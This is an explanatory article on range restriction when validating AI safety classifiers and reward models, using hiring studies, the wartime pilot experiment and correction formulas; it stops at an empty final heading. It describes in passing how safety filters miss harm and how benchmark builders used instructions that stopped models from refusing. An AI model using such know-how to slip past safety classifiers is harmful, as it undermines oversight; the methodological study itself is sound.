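# Range restriction and test motivation in validating safety classifiers and reward models

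## What it means to validate a score on data that were already screened

Range restriction is a statistical problem that arises when researchers can check a test only on cases that passed an earlier selection. Those cases are more alike than the ones the test will be used on, so the test usually looks weaker than it is. Suppose a company that runs a chat assistant wants to replace its safety classifier, a model that scores prompts or responses for harm so that the company can block or review them. Reviewers mark the harmful prompts in last month's chat logs, and the company compares their marks with the new classifier's scores. But the old classifier was running all month, and out of a million prompts it blocked the 3,000 with the highest harm scores, so those never reached the logs. The harmful prompts that remain are the ones the old classifier missed, scattered among a great many ordinary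 ones, and the new classifier does poorly on them.

That result tells the company little about the decision it has to make. It has measured how well the new classifier sorts the leftovers. Once the old classifier is gone, the new one will have to score the whole million, including the 3,000 that were probably easiest to catch. (Had the company planned to keep the old classifier and run the new one behind it, the leftovers would have been a fair sample.)

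Personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose staff, have worked on this problem since the 1940s, using formulas that go back to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1903. The criterion is the outcome they check a test against, such as graduation from flight school or a supervisor's rating. The validity coefficient is the correlation between the test's scores and the criterion, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The target population is everything the test will have to score in use, before any filtering. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, describe a simulated group of 5,000 cases in which the correlation between test and performance was .60. Among the half with the higher test scores, it was .398.

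### Two ways to check a hiring test

An employer can validate a new test in two ways. In a predictive study, applicants take the test, and the employer hires as before and measures the criterion later, typically after the new hires have spent six to twelve months on the job. In a concurrent study, current employees take the test, and the employer collects their performance ratings at about the same time. Much of the concurrent study's appeal is that it gives an answer sooner.

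Testing current employees is faster, but it narrows the range of scores. An older test or an interviewer selected these employees, and Mendoza, Bard and colleagues (2004) point out in *Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs* that they are not a random sample of potential applicants. If the old and new tests measure similar abilities, most of the people who would have failed the new test are missing. Motivation may also differ, because applicants want the job and employees already have it, so the two groups may put different effort into the same questions. A disappointing correlation could come from the narrowed range, the difference in motivation, or a bad test.

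A predictive study still has range restriction, because the employer learns how people perform only if it hires them. Mendoza and colleagues show that the correlation between the new test and performance is biased in both designs. But in a predictive study the employer has the new test's scores for all the applicants, so it can see how much of the spread in scores was lost in hiring and try to correct for it. To avoid the loss altogether, it would have to hire everyone, as the US Army Air Forces once did with a group of wartime pilot candidates.

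### Carrying the terms over to AI

The company in the opening example ran a concurrent study, though it didn't use that term. The same terms apply to reward models, which score how good responses are. Developers use reward models to train another model or to select among its outputs.

| In hiring | For a safety classifier | For a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | All incoming prompts | All responses it will have to score in use |
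| The old test | The existing filter | The curators' rules and their choice of models |
| Employees | Prompts that passed | Responses that made it into the benchmark |
| The new test | The new classifier | The reward model |
| Job performance | The harm label | The quality of the trained model or of the selected answer |

An AI company can come close to testing applicants by scoring live traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's new classifier system in shadow deployment, meaning that it scored live traffic without acting on it, and found that it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. This flag rate measures how often the classifier fires, but it is not a validity coefficient, because without harm labels for the same traffic nobody can tell how often the classifier fires correctly.

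The correspondence is loose in several places. Most studies of safety classifiers report no correlations. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for such classifiers, uses recall (the share of harmful items that a classifier flags), the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that it flags) and F1, which balances recall against the share of flagged items that are harmful. Many commercial services return only a verdict, so there is no spread of scores to measure and Pearson's formulas cannot be applied. Leaving the obvious cases out of a sample will still lower recall, but the effect has to be calculated differently.

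The criterion also differs from job performance, which exists only for people who did the job. A reviewer can still label a blocked prompt if the company kept it. But the assistant never responded to that prompt, so there is no response to label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors order the decisive test only for some patients. In addition, the labels often come from another model. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) checks three widely available safety classifiers against labels from GPT-5-Nano, whose agreement with human labels was .84 on one dataset and .77 on another, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

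Test motivation here means the motivation of the person writing the prompt. Someone who wants dangerous instructions will write differently, and keep trying longer, than a contractor paid to imitate such a person.

### Four ways a validation set gets screened

The simplest case is the one in the opening example, where blocked requests drop out of the data. How much this matters depends on how unevenly harmful and benign requests are blocked, and the difference can be large. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences, some of them toxins and some benign. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76% of the toxins and 7% of the benign sequences, so the missing material was mostly harmful. Measured recall changed by an order of magnitude depending on whether refusals were left out or counted as alarms. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because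 a refusal counted as an alarm is a hit whenever the sequence is a toxin. The figure also does not carry over to the opening example, because these refusals came from the models being tested, while the company's came from an earlier filter.

Conversations are also missing from logs for more ordinary reasons. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Even at OpenAI, they had to exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to share data. They describe their estimates as most representative of this "filtered slice" of traffic. It is hard to guess whether the excluded conversations are more or less harmful than the rest.

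Once a product is running, users learn what it refuses and then stop asking, reword the request or go elsewhere, none of which leaves a blocked prompt to count. Similarly, some people never apply for a job because they expect to fail. Mendoza and colleagues cite research concluding that, in many settings, the spread of scores among applicants is still a fairly accurate estimate of the unrestricted spread. That may not hold for chat traffic, because a user can try again in seconds, whereas a rejected applicant may wait months.

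The evidence on this route is indirect. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. They had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in production. The correlation was .65, which is higher than they had reason to expect, because volunteers may withhold sensitive matters and habits have changed in the meantime. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures tied to agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps, and WildChat contains little of that. So the measurement does depend on who uses a product and what they talk about. But the comparison cannot separate adaptation to a filter from ordinary change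 in what people use AI for, which would require traffic from before and after a filter went live.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for earlier versions of their classifiers so that these versions would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Most of the prompts in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built at the Allen Institute for AI, also come from WildChat.

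Curators also screen data, and their choices can narrow or widen the range. Some keep only the clear items. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a dataset that retains an example only if a majority of AI judges agree on its label. Malik and colleagues cut their benchmark from about 3,000 prompts to 1,865. They discarded around 30% of the items in the factual accuracy section because two AI judges disagreed about them, and they left out of the safety section whole categories on which people dispute what a model should do. These choices are sensible for a benchmark that needs right answers, but they remove ambiguous items from the middle of the range, which can leave a wider spread than the target population has. Psychologists call this range enhancement, and it inflates a correlation for the same reason that range restriction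 shrinks one.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives an idea of how much curated data can inflate a classifier's score. Fomin trained classifiers on 18 collections of prompts, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A typical classifier reached an AUC of .996 on new prompts from the same collections, but .912 on collections it had not been trained on. AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. Range enhancement explains at most part of this gap. The classifiers had learned to recognise the collections themselves, partly by their formatting, and a large gap remained when Fomin looked only at collections that mixed both kinds of prompt.

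Other curators keep the hard items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a benchmark of real conversations that the company chose because its existing models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Evidence from Williams and colleagues supports this warning. They tried to predict whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common when OpenAI released a new model. Among those whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, an earlier set of deliberately difficult prompts gave the right direction 54% of the time, which is close to chance, while replies to a representative sample of conversations gave it 92% of the time. Both sets came from production, so the selection of the prompts is a likely cause of the difference, although the two methods also differed in other ways. The difficult prompts remain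 useful for finding failures, but they are a poor guide to how often failures happen.

The last route to a restricted range involves little deliberate selection. Current models seldom give bad answers to harmful requests, so an evaluator who samples their responses gets similar, mostly acceptable ones. Malik and colleagues needed unsafe responses for their benchmark, but recent models refused correctly so often that the team had to add models with weak safety training and use instructions that stopped other models from refusing. This restores the range, but the bad responses it produces may be easier to detect. In the factual part of the benchmark, where the team compared the two kinds directly, reward models detected errors that a model had made on instruction more easily than errors that arose naturally. If the same is true of unsafe responses, which nobody seems to have checked, a benchmark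 that uses deliberately produced bad examples will make reward models look better than they are.

### How far the transfer is an inference

No published study appears to have estimated range restriction for a deployed safety classifier. The hiring studies show how selection distorts validity coefficients, but not by how much for a filter on chat traffic. In that setting, harmful cases may be a fraction of a percent, and the scores look nothing like the bell curves that the standard formulas work best with.

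The closest observation comes from Malik and colleagues, who tested reward models partly by having each one pick the best of 16 answers to a question, over several sets of questions. When stronger models wrote the answers, more of the 16 were right, the reward models had less to choose between, and their results on one set of questions stopped correlating with their results on another. The researchers went back to a weaker model for the answers. Range restriction would produce this loss of correlation, but the correlations were between one task and another, and no one measured how much the spread had narrowed.

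For a safety classifier, the measurement would require only the spread of the classifier's scores on all incoming prompts and the spread on the prompts that passed the existing filter. A shadow deployment like Anthropic's could supply both if the company recorded whether each prompt passed the existing filter and published the scores along with the flag rate.

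## Selecting on the score being validated

Suppose the company in the opening example wants to know how good its old classifier was before it decides on the new one. Reviewers label some of the prompts that the old classifier let through, and the company correlates the labels with the old classifier's own scores. It is now checking the same score that decided which prompts it could check. Psychologists call this direct restriction. It is the easiest kind to analyse, because the company knows where the cut fell and can see how much of the spread in scores it lost. (Checking a new classifier on the old one's leftovers means selecting on a related score, which is harder to correct for.)

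### Why the correlation falls

If each extra point on a hiring test goes with the same average gain in job performance, a graph of average performance against test score is a straight line. When an employer hires only people above a certain score, the line for those hired has the same slope, because people with a given score still perform the same on average. Performance also varies as much as before among people with equal scores. But the scores of those hired are less spread out, so they account for a smaller share of the variation in performance, and the correlation falls.

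A correlation of .60 means that test scores account for 36% of the variance in performance (.60 squared). If the total variance is 100, scores account for 36 and the other 64 is scatter around the regression line. Halving the spread of scores reduces the 36 to 9, because variance depends on the square of the spread, but leaves the 64 unchanged. Scores then account for 9 of the remaining 73, or about 12%, and the correlation falls to the square root of that, .35.

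For the general case, let R be the correlation in the target population and r the correlation in the restricted sample. The restriction ratio, u, is the standard deviation of the scores in the restricted sample divided by their standard deviation in the target population. Then

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

A researcher usually knows r and u and wants R, which means solving the formula the other way round:

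R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

With r = .35 and u = .50, this gives back .60. Pearson derived the formulas for a study of natural selection, which also removes part of a population before anyone can measure it. Glaisher (1902), the Royal Society's referee, thought the questions did not need so much mathematics (*Referee's report by James Whitbread Lee Glaisher*). *Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947) set out three versions of the correction for the US Army Air Forces, and psychologists still call this one Thorndike's Case 2.

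The correction can work well on real data. *Direct Selection*, an online textbook chapter, uses the scores of 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, the main American college admission tests. The two scores correlate at .66. Among those who scored above 1,200 on the SAT, as if an elite college had admitted only them, the correlation is .43. The spread of SAT scores in that group is 51% of the spread in the full sample. With these two values, the correction gives .68, close to the actual .66.

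The formula also covers range enhancement, where u is greater than 1. In the chapter's example, scores follow a bell curve, and dropping everyone within half a standard deviation of the average increases the spread of scores by 26%. This would raise a correlation of .60 to .69.

The argument about the line and the scatter assumes that the averages lie on one straight line over the whole range (linearity), that the scatter around the line is equally wide at every score, and that the selection used only this score. It does not require a bell curve, which matters only when the full set of scores is missing and a researcher has to work out u from the position of the cut.

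### The wartime pilot experiment

Researchers can check the correction against the true value only if an employer accepts applicants regardless of their scores, as the US Army Air Forces once did. From January 1942 the service used aptitude tests to choose its aircrew. Applicants took a qualifying examination, which 25% to 50% of them failed, depending on the period, and those who passed took a longer set of written and apparatus tests. Psychologists combined the results into a composite score from 1 to 9 for each job, called a stanine. The service raised the minimum stanine during the war until it was rejecting about 70% of the men who took the longer set of tests.

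As a result, nobody could see how the rejected men would have done in training. The psychologists had Pearson's correction, but they also wanted real results, for reasons DuBois (1947) gives in *The Classification Program*. Laymen would find actual results more convincing than calculated ones. Statisticians ought to check the assumptions behind the correction, and some of the mathematics for several successive cuts was still unsolved.

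*The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces* (Flanagan, 1948) describes the resistance the psychologists met when they asked the Air Staff in May 1943 to admit a thousand men whatever their scores. Some regular officers felt that the tests seemed to be working and that it was unwise to run a study that might reveal serious defects in them. Others said that such research belonged in peacetime, or thought the value of the tests was already settled. One officer noticed that the psychologists were also asking for higher minimum scores. The psychologists replied that they couldn't improve the tests without such a study, and they got approval on 21 June.

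About 40 examining boards across the country recruited the men by offering to let them skip five months of college courses and start flight training sooner, at $75 a month instead of $50. The boards accepted volunteers regardless of their scores on the qualifying examination and rejected only those who failed the physical examination or had a criminal record. Headquarters left the stanines out of the men's service records and mixed the men in with ordinary trainees, so test scores could not influence the grades instructors gave. As far as the psychologists could tell, the men knew of nothing special about their group except that they had skipped the college courses.

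Of the 1,143 men who started training, 265 (23%) graduated. Only 16 of the 442 men with pilot stanines of 1 to 3 graduated, compared with 113 of the 199 with stanines of 7 to 9. Twenty of the men had accidents in training planes, four of them fatal. All four fatal accidents involved men with pilot stanines below 7, whom the service would have turned away under its late-war standard, although three of the four were breaking flying regulations at the time.

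Thorndike then compared the correlations in two groups. The first was 1,036 of the men, excluding those who dropped out for medical or administrative reasons. The second was the 136 among them who would have met the late-war standard of passing the qualifying examination and having a pilot stanine of at least 7. The criterion was whether a man got through the first two stages of training. Because this outcome is yes-or-no, the psychologists used biserial correlations, which estimate what the correlation would be if they had measured flying ability on a continuous scale.

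| Score | All 1,036 men | The 136 who met the late-war standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine (the composite) | .64 | .18 |
| General Information | .46 | .20 |
| Instrument Comprehension | .45 | .27 |
| Mechanical Principles | .44 | .03 |
| Complex Coordination | .40 | −.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | .27 | .18 |
| Finger Dexterity | .18 | .00 |

A psychologist who had seen only the right-hand column would have called the composite weak and dropped Complex Coordination, one of the better tests in the set. The service selected on the composite, not on the separate tests, so only the composite was directly restricted. The separate tests lost range because they correlate with it.

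The late-war standard removed 87% of the men. A milder cut lowered the correlations much less. When the psychologists removed only the men who had failed the qualifying examination, about a third of those in training, Flanagan found that the correlations fell by about .05 on average. The composite's correlation fell from .64 to .59.

### Does the correction get back to .64?

DuBois gives the number of men at each stanine, which is enough to calculate u for the men who met the late-war standard and correct the .18. Of the 1,275 men who took the tests, 118 had a pilot stanine of 7, 44 had an 8 and 22 had a 9. The standard deviation among these men is about 0.70, against 2.04 in the whole group, which makes u about .34 and the corrected value .47. With the textbook frequencies for stanines (12% at 7, 7% at 8 and 4% at 9), u is .39 and the corrected value is .43. Thorndike's team also had to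 choose between the theoretical and observed spreads in its routine work, and he calls the choice troublesome. Either correction recovers more than half of the loss, but the result is still well below .64.

With only 136 men, chance alone could explain the shortfall. Starting from .64, the formula predicts a correlation of .27 among the selected men, and the psychologists found .18. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around .18 runs from about .01 to .34, and after correction, the interval runs from about .03 to .72. The true uncertainty is larger, because these are biserial correlations, which vary more from sample to sample than ordinary ones. Thorndike complained that he had no formula for the standard error of a corrected correlation and guessed that it would be substantially larger than usual. Bobko and Rieck (1980), in *Large sample estimators for standard errors of functions of correlation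 coefficients*, later supplied one and confirmed that corrected values can vary considerably more than raw ones.

The men also had to meet two requirements, the qualifying examination and the pilot stanine, whereas Case 2 allows for only one. That probably made little difference here. Of the 405 men in training who had failed the examination, only 12 had a pilot stanine of 7 or more, so the stanine requirement by itself excluded nearly everyone who failed the examination.

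The yes-or-no criterion causes a subtler problem. A biserial correlation assumes that the ability behind the outcome is normally distributed in the group being studied. If it is normally distributed among all applicants, it can't also be among those who remain after a cut. Thorndike's colleagues constructed tables of data with a true correlation of .50, removed the lowest scores and applied the correction. The corrected correlation was too low every time, by 20% in the worst case, where they had removed 60% of the men and 90% of the full group passed. An error of that size would reduce .64 to about .51.

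One of Thorndike's explanations concerns the criterion. The correction requires that instructors fail students in a select group for the same reasons, and with the same accuracy, as in an unselected one, and Thorndike doubted that they did. As the service sent better men into training, the schools were under pressure to keep failing a fixed share of them, and he thought that things other than flying ability increasingly decided who failed. This pressure cannot explain much of the gap between .64 and .18, because the 136 men trained in the same schools, under the same policies, as the other 900. But Thorndike added that it may be harder to tell a good pilot from a very good one than from a bad one, and that would apply to the 136.

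Some evidence for this comes from an officer who spent three months tracing 31 men whose results had contradicted their scores. Fifteen of them had failed despite pilot stanines of 8 or 9. About a third of these fifteen seem to have had poor or unsympathetic instructors, and about half had lacked motivation. A few had suffered a blow such as the death of a brother, and one school had for a time been trying to get rid of as many students as it could. These causes have little to do with what the tests measured. DuBois warns that another observer might have read the same records differently.

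Selection clearly lowered the correlation in the experiment, since .64 lies far outside the interval around the raw .18. But the experiment is a weak test of the correction, because 136 men are too few to tell these explanations apart. Thorndike also had data from routine training on about 137,000 student pilots. Across their 20 classes, the median correlation was .41 before correction and .52 after. The comparable figure from the experiment is the .59 among men who had passed the qualifying examination. The correction again seems to have closed part of the gap, although many of the 137,000 may have taken earlier versions of the tests.

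For those classes Thorndike had a second method, which two statisticians had devised late in the war. It estimates how steeply the share of men who pass climbs as scores rise. It still assumes a bell curve among all applicants, but it assumes nothing about the shape of ability in the selected group. It gave .50 for the pilots and .59 for the navigators, close to the .52 and .61 from Pearson's correction. Thorndike preferred the newer method wherever selection had been direct.

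### When the assumptions fail

Later researchers tested the correction on data that violate its assumptions. Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, state that the correction is exact when the slope of the regression line, divided by the scatter around the line, is the same in the selected group as in the whole population. If this ratio is lower in the selected group, the corrected value is too low, and if it is higher, the corrected value is too high. A straight line with equal scatter guarantees an exact correction, but the correction can also be exact when both assumptions are violated and the effects cancel out.

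Gross and Fleischman used the test scores of 913 schoolchildren to build six data sets, each with a curved relationship between test score and outcome, unequal scatter around it, or both. They kept between 20% and 90% of the children, selecting them by the test under study, by a related test, or by a mixture of the two. When they selected partly or wholly by the related test and kept 90% of the children, the corrected correlation was never more than 14% off. When they kept 70%, it was up to 37% off. In five of the six data sets, the corrected correlation was still closer to the true value than the raw correlation was. In the sixth, the raw correlation was closer almost every time. The relationship in that data set grew steeper and the scatter narrower at higher scores, so the test looked better among high scorers than it was over the whole range, and the correction exaggerated this.

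Even under direct selection, the corrected correlation can be off by as much as .2 when the relation is curved and the scatter is unequal, according to *An improved correction for range restricted correlations* (2016). How much the correction helps also depends on the strength of the true correlation. In *An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range*, the corrected value was always more accurate than the raw one when the true correlation was between .60 and .80, but correcting brought no improvement when it was between .10 and .25. This matters for safety classifiers because the correlation between a score and a rare yes-or-no label is low even when the classifier is good.

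Selection can even raise a correlation. Suppose a classifier gives equal numbers of prompts scores of 1, 2 and 3, and 10%, 70% and 50% of them, respectively, are harmful. These rates are invented and far higher than in real traffic. The classifier separates the 1s from the 2s well, but the 3s are a mixture, perhaps of real attacks and alarming-sounding medical questions. Score and harm correlate at .33 over all the prompts, but at .61 among those left after a filter blocks every 3. A validation sample of prompts that passed a filter therefore does not always understate a classifier's quality. Here the company would conclude that its classifier is excellent because the sample left out the scores on which the classifier does worst.

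### A filter that blocks the highest scores

An employer usually keeps the highest-scoring applicants, while a safety filter removes the highest-scoring prompts. If scores follow a bell curve, the formula depends on what fraction is removed, not on which end it comes from. The table applies the formula to a classifier that blocks the highest-scoring prompts and whose scores correlate at .60 with how harmful prompts are.

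| Share of prompts blocked | Restriction ratio (u) | Correlation among prompts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | .60 |
| Top 1% | .97 | .59 |
| Top 5% | .90 | .56 |
| Top 20% | .76 | .50 |

These losses look small compared with those in the pilot data. The late-war standard removed 87% of the men, and no chat product could block close to that share of its traffic. The filter in the opening example blocked 0.3%, which would lower the correlation from .60 to .595. Going by these figures, a company could ignore direct restriction.

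That conclusion depends on treating harm like job performance, as a quality that every prompt has to some degree and that rises steadily with the score. Under that assumption, the 99% of prompts that pass contain nearly all the information about how well the classifier works. In real traffic, most prompts are harmless, and the share of harmful ones is close to zero over most of the score range and climbs steeply at the top, the part the filter removes. The relationship between score and harm is therefore far from linear, and the scatter around it varies with the score.

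For example, suppose 1,000 prompts in a million are harmful, and their scores average three standard deviations above those of the harmless ones, with the same spread. The classifier is good, since it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 98% of the time, but harm is so rare that the correlation between score and label is only .09. Now suppose the filter blocks the 10,000 prompts with the highest scores (the top 1%), including about 740 of the harmful ones. Among the prompts that pass, the correlation falls to .03. The spread of scores has hardly changed (u = .97), so the formula gives an expected correlation of .09 after filtering. Using the formula to correct the observed .03 for range restriction still gives .03, when the correlation across all prompts is .09.

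The company could not have detected the error from the scores of the prompts that passed, because they look almost exactly like the scores of all prompts. Only a small group is missing, but it contained most of the harm. The example uses invented traffic, and real scores may behave better or worse, but it shows that a restriction ratio close to 1 does not rule out this error when harm is concentrated in the tail.

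The remedy, which the Army Air Forces chose, is to collect the criterion for cases the filter would have removed. This is much easier for prompts than it was for pilots, as long as the company kept the blocked ones. In the example above, 500 randomly chosen blocked prompts would include about 37 harmful ones, while 500 of the prompts that passed would probably include none. The company can then weight the blocked group at 1% and the passed group at 99%, and estimate the correlation for all traffic without Pearson's formula. It could also use the idea behind Thorndike's preferred method and report the share of harmful prompts at each score level, which would show directly where the line bends.

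## Selecting on a related score

When a company tests a new classifier on the prompts that its old classifier let through, the new classifier's scores lose range only to the extent that they correlate with the old ones. This is called indirect range restriction. It is the usual kind in hiring, because employers rarely choose staff on one test alone. Personnel psychologists have disagreed sharply since 2022 about how much it distorts validity estimates.

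Call the score that did the selecting Z, the score under test X, and the criterion Y. For the company, Z is the existing filter's score, X is the new classifier's score and Y is harm. As before, R refers to the target population and r to the restricted sample. *Indirect Selection*, a companion chapter to *Direct Selection*, gives the restriction ratio of X as

u_x² = 1 − R_zx²(1 − u_z²)

If X and Z are uncorrelated, u_x is 1 and X keeps its full spread. If they correlate perfectly, u_x equals u_z, which amounts to direct restriction. In between, the loss of spread in X is less than proportional to the correlation, because the formula squares the correlation. An employer who hires the top half of applicants on an interview cuts the spread of interview scores to 60% of what it was. A test that correlates .50 with the interview keeps 92% of its spread.

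The correlation between X and Y also depends on how well Z predicts Y. Let k be the share of Z's variance that selection removed, which is 1 − u_z². Then

r_xy = (R_xy − k·R_zx·R_zy) / √[(1 − k·R_zx²)(1 − k·R_zy²)]

Selection removes part of the association between X and Y that runs through Z, which appears in the numerator. It also narrows the spread of both variables in the denominator, which raises the correlation, but usually not enough to offset the loss in the numerator. Like Pearson's formula for direct restriction, this formula assumes linear relationships with equal scatter along the line.

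The formula can explain an odd result in the pilot data. The correlation between Complex Coordination and success fell from .40 to −.03, although the service had not selected on that test. The composite correlated .64 with success and had a restriction ratio of .34. With those values, the formula gives a correlation of zero after selection for any test that originally correlated .40 with success and .71 with the composite. A correlation of .71 would not be unusual for one of the composite's components.

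### Two equally good classifiers

Suppose the existing filter blocks the top 20% of prompts. No real product blocks that many, but the large share makes the effect easy to see. The restriction ratio of the filter's scores is .764, so k is .417. The filter and two new classifiers all correlate .60 with harm over the whole traffic. The first new classifier works much like the filter and correlates .80 with it. The second works differently and correlates .30 with it. For the first, the formula gives

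r_xy = (.60 − .417 × .80 × .60) / √[(1 − .417 × .80²)(1 − .417 × .60²)] = .400 / .789 = .51

For the second it gives .58. The table adds three more classifiers that also correlate .60 with harm over the whole traffic.

| Correlation with the existing filter | Restriction ratio of the new classifier's scores | Correlation with harm among prompts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| .00 | 1.00 | .65 |
| .30 | .98 | .58 |
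| .60 | .92 | .53 |
| .80 | .86 | .51 |
| 1.00 (a copy of the filter) | .76 | .50 |

On the screened set, these equally good classifiers score higher the less they resemble the filter. The one that shares nothing with the filter looks better than it is, because the filter has removed variation in harm that this classifier could not have explained.

The distortion can also rank the worse of two classifiers higher. A classifier that correlates only .55 with harm over all traffic, and .30 with the filter, correlates .53 with harm on the screened set, where it beats the better classifier that resembles the filter. A company that buys the winner on the screened set would be making a mistake if it wants to replace the filter, but not if it wants a second classifier to run behind the filter.

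### The corrections that went too far

Hiring researchers do the same calculation with less information, because a study of current employees does not supply the spread of scores among applicants. Researchers doing meta-analyses therefore took the restriction ratio from the few studies that reported one and applied it to all of them. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that this practice, which they said they had used and taught themselves, had led the field to overstate the validity of many hiring methods.

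Only predictive studies could report a ratio, and in many of them the employer had used the test under study to choose among applicants, which restricts its range a great deal. But most validation studies are concurrent, meaning that they test current employees. In the seven collections whose make-up Sackett and colleagues give, 74% to 98% of the studies were concurrent. Employers had hired these people by some other method, so any restriction on the new test was indirect and, in the view of Sackett and colleagues, usually slight.

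One of their examples is a European meta-analysis of ability tests by Salgado and colleagues (2003). It had restriction ratios for 20 of 120 studies, averaging .62, and used them to raise the correlation between test scores and job performance from .40 to .62. Yet 78% of the studies had tested current employees. Salgado and colleagues had also calculated about half of the ratios from hiring rates, which assumes that each employer selected only on the test. Sackett and colleagues checked that assumption for 174 American colleges, which admitted 62% of their applicants on average. If the colleges had selected only on SAT scores, the restriction ratio would have been about .65, but it was about .83.

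The best-known figure in the field, .51, came from a different shortcut. The US Employment Service ran more than 700 studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery, and Hunter (1983) analysed the older ones. In jobs of medium complexity, the average correlation between ability and supervisors' ratings was .28. Allowing for error in the ratings raised it to .36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to .51. That became the standard value after Schmidt and Hunter used it in a widely cited 1998 summary. Hunter had no applicants' scores, so he pooled the employees from all the jobs and treated the spread of their scores as the spread among each job's applicants, which gave a restriction ratio of .67. But the people who apply for one job are more alike than the workforce as a whole, and none of the employers had used the battery to hire.

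Sackett and colleagues put the figure at .31, which is .20 lower. About .15 of the drop comes from leaving out Hunter's correction. The rest comes from using a different set of studies, which covers jobs at every level of complexity and includes the Employment Service's newer studies and European data. Estimates for most other methods that had ranked high fell by .10 to .20. The estimate for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, fell from .51 to .42, and they became the best single predictor.

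They made no correction where they found no sound basis for one, and they recommend as a general rule that researchers do the same, reporting the uncorrected figure and noting that it is probably somewhat low. They reason that omitting the correction introduces little error in a typical concurrent study, whereas borrowing one from a predictive study can inflate the result enormously.

### How much range do employees lose?

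The case for leaving out the correction depends on how closely a new test correlates with the method used to hire people. Sackett and colleagues searched for correlations between different hiring methods and found none above about .50. For instance, ability tests correlate .30 with structured interviews and up to .50 with assessment centres, where applicants work through simulated tasks. Sackett and colleagues then calculated how much of the spread in a new test's scores would remain among the people hired. The table shows some of their values.

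| Correlation between old method and new test | Top 50% hired | Top 30% hired | Top 10% hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .97 | .97 | .96 |
| .50 | .92 | .90 | .89 |
| .70 | .83 | .80 | .76 |
| .90 | .69 | .63 | .56 |

The formula for u_x reproduces these values to within about .01. The values assume a test without measurement error. Random error in test scores is uncorrelated with the old method, so selection doesn't change its spread, and the spread of observed scores shrinks less than these values indicate. If a fifth of the variance in test scores is random error, the .90 in the middle of the second row becomes .92.

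Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute this. They think a very high correlation between the old method and the new test is plausible, and they cite studies in which hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They summarize Sackett as saying that the spread falls below .90 only if the correlation is as high as .90 and the employer hires as few as 30%. Sackett's table does not support that reading. With those two values, the spread is .63, and it drops below .90 at a correlation of only .60 if the employer hires the top half.

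Other thresholds in this debate refer to different things. Sackett and colleagues expect the correlation between two different kinds of method to be about .50 at most. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) say that indirect restriction has a large effect when the correlation is about .70 or higher. Their first paper also mentions .80 and .90 as the correlation needed to produce Hunter's ratio of .67. Both can be right, because the required correlation depends on how much random error the test contains and how few applicants the employer hires.

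Oh and colleagues have a better case when they argue that Sackett's calculations understate how much restriction reduces validity, because the calculations use the Case IV correction. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, explain that Case IV's key assumption is that selection affects the outcome only through the test under study. If the old selection method predicts performance in its own right, the assumption is false and the loss of validity is usually greater than the calculations show.

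Sackett's own estimates show how much this can matter. Suppose an employer hires the top half of applicants on a structured interview that correlates .42 with performance, then gives those it hired an ability test that correlates .31 with performance and .30 with the interview among applicants. The employees' test scores have 97% of the spread of the applicants' scores. Under the Case IV assumption, the test's correlation with performance among employees would be .30, but the three-variable formula gives .25. Few employers follow interview scores so strictly, so the correlation would often drop less in practice, but a restriction ratio close to 1 does not show that the drop is small.

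Sackett's table of corrected validities for ability tests has a smaller problem. Its entries fit the Case IV formula if the test's reliability (the share of variance that is not random error) is .80 among employees, but the table of spreads is based on a reliability of .80 among applicants. If both tables use .80 among applicants, the largest entry rises from .50 to about .60. The entries rise by at most .01 when the old method and the test correlate at .50 or less, so the inconsistency does not affect the main argument.

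A newer correction, Case V, drops the assumption that selection works only through the test, but it needs the restriction ratio of the outcome, which employers seldom have. *Indirect Selection* tries corrections with and without the assumption on students who took the SAT and the ACT. In the full sample, SAT mathematics scores correlate .61 with ACT scores. Among students who scored above 600 on the verbal part of the SAT, the correlation is .49. The correction that keeps the assumption raises this to .57, and Case V raises it to .69. Case V should have done better, because the ACT also tests English and selection on verbal scores must have affected it directly, but it overshot. One example cannot settle which method is better in general, but it shows that a researcher can overcorrect even with the right account of how selection worked.

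### What the evidence supports

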